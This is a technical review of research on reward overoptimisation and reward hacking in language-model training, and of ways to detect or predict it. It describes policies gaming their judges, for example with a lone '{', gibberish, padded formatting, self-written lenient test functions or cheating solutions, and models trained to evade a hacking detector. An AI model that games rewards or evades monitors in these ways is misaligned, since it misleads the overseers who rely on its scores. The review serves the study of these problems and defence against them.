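Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied three of these algorithms to models that summarise Reddit posts. Their gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, this share rose and then fell. The policies allowed to diverge most often scored best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

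Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted them about equally well. The measurements therefore don't establish how fast quality falls beyond the peak. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor accuracy on the preference pairs tracked the GPT-4 score, so a developer watching only those two figures would have seen no sign of the decline.

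In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a now common way of computing rewards for open-ended tasks. An AI judge checks each reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the reply meets. The proxy judge was GPT-4o mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, at 20 times the price. The gold judge is too expensive to score every training reply, but it can be used for a test every 20 steps.

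The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, with rubrics written by physicians. The proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score of a second model, trained on science prompts, fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

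The science result is the stronger evidence, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true peak. If the medical model had never changed and each of its 30 evaluations had a standard error of 1 point, its highest score would still have been about 2 points above its true level on average. Noise of that size could explain a good part of the 3-point fall in the medical result, but not the fall of more than 21 points in the science result.

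Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve without bending it. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could bend the curve, so they also examined the replies. Late in training, the replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science reply ran to the length limit. In the medical test at step 600, only the proxy judge gave credit on 41.5% of criteria, and only the gold judge did on 2.5%.

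One remedy, rubric dropout, randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step, so a trick for satisfying one criterion is not rewarded every time. All replies to the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

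The medical gains are uncertain because almost every setting had only one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. Its two runs had gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout, so only the first suggests a useful gain.

### Stopping after repeated falls

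A developer with a held-out score can stop training once the score has fallen $k$ times in a row. This rule gives no warning before the peak, unlike the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which tries to act before the true reward can fall. In the medical run, with a test every 20 steps and $k=3$, the earliest possible alarm after the peak would have come at step 300, 60 steps after the peak. The delay wastes computing time, but it need not harm the final model if the developer has saved the earlier checkpoints.

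Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a rule, *EvalStop*, for computing platforms that run many customers' training jobs. EvalStop adds 1 to a counter whenever an evaluation score is lower than the previous one, and otherwise resets the counter to 0. When the counter reaches $k$, which is 2 by default for training on human feedback, EvalStop ends the job and keeps the best checkpoint.

The evidence for EvalStop comes entirely from a simulator. In 60% of the simulated human-feedback runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the other 40%, it improved until the end. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the failing runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98.3% of its alarms were right. If only 5% of runs failed, about 78% of alarms would be right at the same recall and false-positive rate. EvalStop also did worse with noisier evaluations. At the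 highest noise level that Zhang and colleagues tried, its false-positive rate rose to 14% and its recall dropped to 70%.

The shape of the healthy runs flatters the 1.5% figure. They kept improving, so real gains offset the noise, whereas many sound runs level off. Suppose that the true outcome has stopped changing and that each score contains independent noise. Any $k+1$ consecutive scores are then equally likely to come in any order, and only one of the $(k+1)!$ possible orders is an unbroken fall. The probability of a false alarm in one such window is therefore $1/(k+1)!$, or about 4% for $k=3$. Repeated checks add to the risk:

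| Falls required ($k$) | False alarm in one window | At least one in 10 evaluations | At least one in 20 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 77% | 97% |
| 3 | 4% | 23% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 11% |

Using more test questions does not change these figures, because the rule treats a fall of 0.1 points the same as a fall of 10. Larger tests would help if the rule also required a minimum fall, such as two standard errors below the best earlier score. The 4% chance of three falls in a row also assumes that the noise is independent between checkpoints, which may not hold. If quality drifts at random from one checkpoint to the next, each change is a fall with probability one half, and the chance of three in a row rises to 12.5%.

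Raising $k$ reduces false alarms but can leave too few evaluations to trigger a true one. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, EvalStop stopped 93 simulated jobs at $k=2$ and only 2 at $k=4$. At $k=2$, evaluating after every 5% instead raised the share of computing time saved from 10% to 24%. However, more frequent evaluations also create more chances for a false alarm on a plateau. A sensible compromise is to pause at an alarm and compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one on fresh questions, so that a false alarm adds one test instead of leaving the run unfinished.

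### Errors in the gold score

In these experiments the gold score comes from another model, an answer key or, in coding runs, often a hidden test suite, which can pass a faulty program. Gao and colleagues give the replies their method selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a wordy sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge". The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions, and those averages still depend on how the gold model scores replies.

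Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. They also note that reward models tend to be correlated. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, a policy can exploit it while both scores rise, so the gold score may peak later than the real outcome. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble of proxies would also fail to reveal a mistake they all share.

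The gold judge in the story-writing experiments agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. That agreement is weak evidence of its reliability on stories written by a heavily optimised policy. In one run, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. The judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect this repetition across the whole set.

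Raychev and colleagues also had a second judge compare the policies. The gold judge had usually preferred policies trained with proxies that give a verdict directly to those trained with proxies that reason first. The second judge shared that preference in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to an even split to confirm it.

Real human preferences produce the same rise and fall. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found that the share of replies people preferred rose and then fell as policies optimised a reward model trained on human choices. Simulated annotators reproduced the decline when the researchers added variability to their judgements, but plain GPT-4 judgements did not. Gao and colleagues found a decline even with perfectly consistent labels, so variability is not always necessary. Still, a single consistent AI judge can miss a decline that people would notice.

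## Warning signs when no better score is available

Developers who train a model for real use rarely have a gold score, so they have to rely on signs they can compute from the reward model, the policy's outputs and the training logs. Each sign depends on an assumption about how hacked replies differ from good ones, and it won't detect hacking that violates that assumption.

### Disagreement between reward models

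Reward models that learn from the same comparisons should roughly agree about ordinary replies, because the data constrains their scores there. On unusual replies the data constrains them less, and accidents of training make more difference. If a policy starts to exploit a style that one model overrates by accident, the other models' scores should lag behind. Disagreement could therefore grow before quality falls. The usual measure is the variance of the $k$ scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ around their average $\bar R$:

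$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)^2.$$

Suppose five models score two replies. All five give the first reply a 2, and they give the second 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Both replies average 2, but the variance is 0 for the first and 4 for the second.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with a gold-score design. They trained five proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They then optimised a policy against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Under the second reward, with a multiple of 0.5, the two replies in the example would earn 2 and 0.

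Under best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 replies, neither of these cautious rewards led to over-optimisation. The plain average led to over-optimisation when the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rewards reduced over-optimisation but ended it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

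Disagreement therefore helps identify which replies a proxy overrates. But Coste and colleagues used it as a penalty, not as a warning sign, so their results don't show how early it would warn of a failure or how often it would give a false alarm.

The variance is also blind to any error that all the models share. Write each score as $R_i = V + c + e_i$, where $V$ is the true value, $c$ is the shared error and $e_i$ is the model's own error. Subtracting the average gives

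$$R_i-\bar R = e_i-\bar e,$$

and $c$ has dropped out. If all five models overrate a reply by 5 points, the variance is 0 and even the lowest score is 5 points too high. Coste and colleagues note that the lowest score protects against over-optimisation only if at least one model does not overestimate. Their five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same mislabelled pairs, so some shared error is likely. Eisenstein and colleagues put the general conclusion in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (2023): "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Rising disagreement is a good reason to read some outputs, but steady agreement is only weak reassurance.

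### Outliers inside the reward model

A single reward model may also hold useful evidence in its internal representation of a reply. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that first condenses each reply into a list of numbers and then computes the score from that list. Its training maximises

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ is the condensed representation and $Y$ is the human preference. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps information that predicts human choices. The second discards the rest, such as length where length is irrelevant, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. Ordinary replies should then occupy a compact region, and replies that earn their scores in some new way should fall outside it.

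The cluster separation index measures how far the policy's replies have moved from that region. An analyst first groups the trained policy's replies into clusters $C_1,\dots,C_n$ and finds the centre $c_i$ of each. The next step is to measure the distance from each centre to the nearest reply from the starting policy. Finally, the analyst multiplies each distance by the number of replies in the cluster and adds up the results:

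$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|C_i|\,\min_{s\in S_0}\lVert c_i-s\rVert,$$

where $S_0$ is the set of the starting policy's replies. If 100 replies form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 10. If 10 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, it rises to 59. Because the index is a sum, it also grows with the number of replies, so checkpoints need samples of equal size.

Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against a standard reward model. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, but it stayed much lower when they used InfoRM as the reward. They also asked GPT-4 to identify over-optimised replies from symptoms such as excessive caution and meaningless repetition, and most of the replies it picked were far from those of the starting policy. The jump shows when outliers appeared, but not how long before or after that the replies got worse.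 Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor has "some latency".

The method depends on InfoRM's compact representation, because outliers in ordinary reward models corresponded only weakly to over-optimised replies. A developer with an ordinary reward model could still train an InfoRM model as a separate monitor. The index can also miss a policy that gives the same stock answer to everything. It measures the distance to the nearest reply from the starting policy, so the score would be low if the starting policy had given a similar answer even once.

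A later version, from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaces the index with a simpler figure, the share of replies that are outliers. They measure each reply's distance from the average starting reply, adjusted for how much the starting replies vary in each direction. A reply is an outlier if a distance that large would have less than a 1% chance under a bell-shaped distribution. If the bell-curve assumption holds, about 10 in 1,000 replies from an unchanged policy will be flagged, so 50 would be a clear change. They found that hacked replies stood out as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. But a high share of outliers, like a large KL divergence, shows only that the policy has changed, not whether it has improved.

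The policy's hidden states, or internal activations, also reflect human preferences. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that two replies with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and that the difference grew in deeper layers. They fed these states into a reward model and kept updating it as the policy changed. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Replacing the states with random noise removed the benefit to the policy.

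This experiment has not shown that hidden states give a warning. More similar states also went with smaller differences in the reward model's score, so the states track both the proxy and the preference. A warning would need to distinguish the two, especially when they diverge.

### Changing the form but not the content

A reply that deserves its score should keep most of it when someone changes only the layout. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a test. For each reply $y$ they generate five variants with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keep the length within 5%. They generate five more by paraphrasing the text or extracting its key information while keeping the format. With $J$ as the judge's score, they compute

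$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}}=J(y)-\text{average }J(\text{format variants}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{cnt}}=J(y)-\text{average }J(\text{content variants}),$$

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high $G$ means that the score depends mostly on format. They flag replies with $G$ above 0.6, a threshold they chose on a separate set of human-labelled examples. Two of their examples show why the test can help where the judge's score does not:

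| Reply | Judge | Humans | $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, with many bullet points and headings | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
| Clear and concise | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Akter and colleagues describe $G$ as lying between 0 and 1, but that is true only if neither difference is negative. If paraphrasing had raised the first reply's score by 0.40 instead of 0.12, $G$ would have been about −3.4 and the reply would have passed. Treating negative differences as zero would fix this.

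The test also requires variants that keep the meaning. Software checks that each variant is similar to the original and that the two texts imply each other. About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed, and human reviewers agreed that 87% of a sample were equivalent. When format variants failed the checks, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. But a content variant that keeps the meaning changes the wording more than the substance, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is a rough measure of how much content affects the judge's scores.

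The researchers trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on four tasks, using two training methods and two AI judges, for 32 combinations. They saved 10 checkpoints from each run, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of replies. The headline precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% match the results for one setting, the smaller model trained on summaries with GPT-4 as judge. In other tables, precision is 71.7% and recall is 75.2% over all 1,200 examples.

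Both sets of figures come from combining the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Without the stress test, precision fell from 71.7% to 68.1% and recall from 75.2% to 70.8%, so the test helped modestly. On the same examples, the combination had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.734, compared with 0.687 for disagreement among reward models and 0.534 for length alone.

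In the headline setting, 19% of replies exploited the judge. If only 5% did, precision would fall to about 40% at the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. These figures describe alarms about individual replies, but Akter and colleagues decide whether to intervene in a training run by checking whether more than 10% of a batch exceeds the threshold. If errors are independent, a batch of 100 sound replies would still exceed that 10% limit about one time in 20.

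The paper reports a median warning of three checkpoints before failure, with the middle half of cases between two and four. In runs with 10 checkpoints, three would be nearly a third of training. But failure here is the point where people prefer the policy's replies less than half the time. Their preference may have been falling for a while by then, so an alarm three checkpoints earlier could still come after the decline began.

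The evidence for that lead time has two further weaknesses. First, the paper's early alarms came from falling correlation between judge and human scores, so they required the human ratings that the stress test is meant to save. For GPT-4, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the run. Second, the paper's monitoring protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, yet the alarm came at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for the other judge. The three-checkpoint figure is therefore poor evidence of how much warning the stress test would give by itself.

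The stress test caught 76% of hacking that relied on format, but only 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of sycophantic agreement and 18% of invented citations. The last three still work when the layout changes. Developers could design variants to test for other tricks, but only for those they already suspect.

A warning sign can become less useful when it is used as a training reward, because the policy may learn to suppress the sign while keeping the exploit. In a related test, Akter and colleagues trained models with a description of the stress test and instructions to keep exploiting the judge while evading detection. Detection precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9%, recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7%, and the false-alarm rate more than doubled to 12.3%.

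### Planting a bias to date the onset

It is hard to measure a detector's lead time if nobody knows when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the flaw themselves. One AI judge scores each reply against a rubric, and a second checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The reward is

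$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers record both parts, they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without improving.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of four biases on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They defined its onset as the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring replies containing the planted feature both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

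| Dataset and planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, polite closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| General, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| General, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| General, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

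The odds ratio in the last column compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. For example, if the feature appears in 20% of successful replies (odds of 0.25) and 10% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.11), the ratio is 2.25. Features with lower ratios generally had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good replies it appears in, so the policy learns to use it sooner.

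This sign was available 8 to 418 steps before every onset. But there were only six runs, and the ratio is noisy. For the format bias, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. All six runs ended in hacking, so the ratio indicates how soon hacking might come, not whether it will. Calculating it also requires the clean score to decide which replies succeeded. Without one, a developer would need people to check a sample of early replies.

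A pattern's growing share among high-scoring replies is easier to monitor, because once someone has guessed the pattern, they can count it at each checkpoint using ordinary logs. In five of the six runs, the pattern's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. However, the experiment cannot show how early this sign appears, because onset is defined partly by that share.

The researchers built an AI agent to find the pattern by searching the logs, without seeing the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late checkpoints, proposes a pattern, counts how often it appears, and then narrows down when it began to spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. A simpler monitor read three replies at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed hacking in three of the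 six runs. Showing this monitor the proxy score did not help. A friendly invitation to ask more questions looks harmless at the end of a single reply and becomes suspicious only when it spreads through the best-scoring replies.

The agent had the full log, including what came after the hacking began, so the test measured how well it could date the start of the hacking in retrospect. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because every run it examined contained hacking.

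### Sudden changes in behaviour

Such trends give a warning only if hacking develops slowly enough. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made agents more capable, for example with larger networks or longer training, and found that some crossed a threshold at which their behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward fell sharply. Results from weaker agents would not have revealed the threshold. The researchers therefore proposed an anomaly-detection task, in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, and tested several simple detectors on it.

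In a separate study of game-playing and simulated-robot agents, Akter and colleagues judged that 67% of hacking emerged gradually, 24% suddenly and 9% intermittently. Gradual cases developed over 200 or more training episodes, while sudden ones took 10 to 20. A developer who checks every 50 episodes would usually find a sudden shift already complete.

The same study also tested general-purpose anomaly detectors on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. One of these detectors, which learned to reconstruct normal behaviour and raised an alarm when its reconstruction was poor, had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 67.1%. A set of six specialised detectors had a higher precision (78.4%) and recall (81.7%), but some of them need the true reward to compare with the proxy.

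Novelty is an ambiguous sign here, as it was for outliers in a reward model. When the researchers examined 50 of the specialised detectors' false alarms, 42% came from legitimate new strategies. For example, a simulated running robot set off an alarm while exploring backward movement, and this exploration later improved its energy efficiency by 12%. The detectors also missed some cases, and slow drift accounted for 22% of those the researchers examined.

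### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Developers already measure how often a reward model picks the reply that people prefer in a fixed set of test comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy is. They trained 10 reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and optimised a policy against each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold score for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the policy's gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimising the gold score directly.

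More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies. The rank correlation was 0.753 for best-of-$n$ and 0.610 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would be a perfect match. Based on Kendall's tau, another correlation measure, the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-$n$ and 73% under reinforcement learning, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. Some reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

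Accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting a poor reward model, but not as a warning sign during training. It stays fixed while the policy changes, so it cannot indicate when a turning point is near. The experiment may also overstate how useful accuracy is. Randomly flipped labels make a reward model less reliable in general, but a policy does most damage by exploiting a consistent mistake, which may affect few of the test comparisons and so barely lower accuracy.

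How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the test comparisons. For reinforcement learning, it predicted best when the preferred reply ranked near the top by gold score and the rejected one came from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to stronger optimisation, which moves the policy towards high-scoring replies, so errors among them matter more. Rewriting the test prompts to differ from those used to judge the policy weakened the prediction. Developers can therefore make accuracy more informative by testing the reward model on good replies to the prompts that matter, not only on pairs where one reply is plainly bad.

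## Predicting reward hacking before training starts

Apart from a reward model's test accuracy, the signs described so far appear only after training has begun, when some of the money is already spent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on a new model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, its teams were building training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A review during a month-long freeze flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A developer who cannot fix every flaw in advance needs to know which ones a policy is likely to exploit, and how soon.

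### Judges that accept nonsense

Fixed rules often reject correct maths answers written in an unexpected form, so some developers have a language model compare each answer with the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small model to do this. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. But when they used it to train a policy, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 iterations. The policy was earning rewards with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish.

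The judge had similar flaws before fine-tuning. In a test on 471 problems, it accepted empty symbols such as "{" 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. Yet the policy trained against the original judge did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to do so. Testing a judge alone can therefore identify wrong answers it would reward, but can't predict which of them a policy will produce.

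### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two. They study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A hacking pattern can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Its exposure is therefore

$$\text{exposure}=p\times f,$$

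where $p$ is the share of the starting policy's replies that show the pattern and $f$ is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it. Multiplying by the number of replies per training step gives the expected number of rewarded hacks per step, the scale used below. Here is an invented example with 256 replies per step:

| Pattern | Share of replies | False-acceptance rate | Rewarded hacks per step |
|---|---|---|---|
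| A | 2.0% | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| C | 2.5% | 0.10 | 0.6 |

The judge accepts B most often and the policy produces C most often, but A has the highest exposure.

To measure false acceptance, Lyu and colleagues submitted a fixed string for each of 14 known patterns as the answer to 471 problems. One judge accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Another accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost never accepted the other strings. A string's acceptance rate could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings, so the exact wording matters. They measured the other factor by sampling 4,000 replies from the starting policy, about 5% of the number generated in a training run.

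The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 replies. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with hacking strings. Across three versions, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0% of the examples, with a different share in each version. This made a pattern's frequency independent of how readily the judge accepted it.

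### What exposure predicted

The main experiment used seven judges and had 36 training runs of 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern named, of 12 | AUROC in 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
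| False-acceptance rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Share of starting replies | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The AUROCs for exposure and false acceptance are close because most cases are easy. Only 9 of the 336 combinations of run and pattern ended in exploitation, and in many of the others the judges rarely accepted the pattern. Predicting which pattern will be exploited first is harder, and exposure has a clear advantage there. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on neither factor, like A in the example.

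An AUROC of 0.379 means that policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges more, but the core runs had only four judges, with a single accuracy figure for each. Two of them were the original and fine-tuned judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge also accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

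No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern above that level, and 12 of those ended in exploitation. None of the other eight runs did. The researchers took the threshold from the core runs, so the nine runs with three other judges are the fairer test. The threshold correctly predicted the outcome in eight of those nine.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps beforehand, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold. For pattern A, the fitted formula predicts onset at about step 89, with a 90% range of roughly 50 to 165.

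Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure ranked them differently from one of its two factors. The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs, which guessing would achieve once in 64 attempts. The higher exposure was always more than twice the lower, so these runs did not test close cases. All six onsets fell within the predicted ranges, but they came at only 62% to 73% of the step given by the central estimate, so a developer relying on that estimate would have acted too late.

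The other four runs repeated an earlier run with one pattern blocked, as a developer might do to patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four, while the false-acceptance rate did so in none. Blocking the pattern originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because the model exploited a different pattern instead.

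### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The core runs came in 12 pairs. In each pair, one run trained on hard problems and the other on easy ones, with everything else the same. The starting policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Exploitation occurred in seven of the hard-problem runs and in none of the easy-problem runs, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

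GRPO's scoring helps explain this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of a group of eight replies, each accepted reply receives a score, or advantage, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If a judge accepts one reply out of eight, that reply receives an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each receives 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of replies to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of replies to easy ones. The advantage for an accepted hack was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

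Rejected hacks matter too, because training discourages them. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other replies. Its expected advantage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For pattern A, with $f=0.60$, the expected advantage is 1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all replies and −0.08 when it accepts 64%. Training on easy problems would therefore slightly discourage A despite its high exposure. A small difference in acceptance rates also helps explain the failed prediction among the blocked runs, where the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems and the starting policy's replies 26% of the time. Multiplying the expected advantage by the pattern's frequency raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

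The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Easy tasks also don't always protect against hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports on writing tasks that gave a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". Half the replies contained the word after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, after 47 when it was trivial and after 77 when it was moderately hard. The bonus was added to the task score, so replies with the word scored higher even when all the replies did the task perfectly. By contrast, when the only score is a single pass-or-fail verdict, a hack cannot earn more than a correct answer.

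### Seeded patterns and later takeovers

Three runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even against the most vulnerable judge, so it remains unclear whether exposure predicts hacking that develops from naturally rare behaviour. Rare behaviour can still become common with further training. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, a rewarded word appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start and 48% after 100 steps.

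Seeding can also happen by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a stronger model's solutions, keeping all those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two models that had not hacked without this fine-tuning then reached peak hacking rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning, although another model of similar size still did not hack. In further experiments with 2,000 examples each, models fine-tuned on larger shares of cheating solutions started hacking earlier. Exposure should therefore be measured after fine-tuning, on the exact policy that will enter reinforcement learning.

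Very rare patterns are hard to measure by sampling. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tested a statistical shortcut for estimating hacking rates, but its estimates early in training were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The experiment also used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what happens after the first pattern spreads. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern had taken over from the first by step 300. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance approaches that pattern's rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In all six of the study's runs where a second pattern was exploited later, the judge accepted it more often than the first. A developer planning a long run should therefore also check any pattern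 with a high false-acceptance rate, even if its exposure is low.

All of this evidence comes from one small policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns that researchers already knew. A larger policy might use a pattern that is not among these 14.

### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when hacking will become dominant. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's replies are hacks. It uses data from 325 runs that trained models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems. In the main set-up, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code but does not show it. The model can earn full reward by writing its own, more lenient version of the function.

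A policy that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach the 50% threshold, so the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. Changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of replies per prompt could also move the onset substantially, even with the same starting policy.

In Prime Intellect's experiment, by contrast, rewarded words that were more common at the start spread faster. A word that began in 0.31% of stories took 45 steps to reach half of them, one that began in 1.56% took 18, and one that began in 7.81% took 11. But that experiment kept the model and training settings fixed, and every use of the word earned the bonus. The initial rate can be informative when little else changes, yet still be a poor way to compare different models or training plans. The odds ratios from Wang and colleagues also help predict onset, but they are available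 only after the first 60 steps of training.

SimHack replaces the language model with a table that gives, for each training prompt, the probability that a reply will be correct, a hack or something else. The starting probabilities come from sampling the language model before training.

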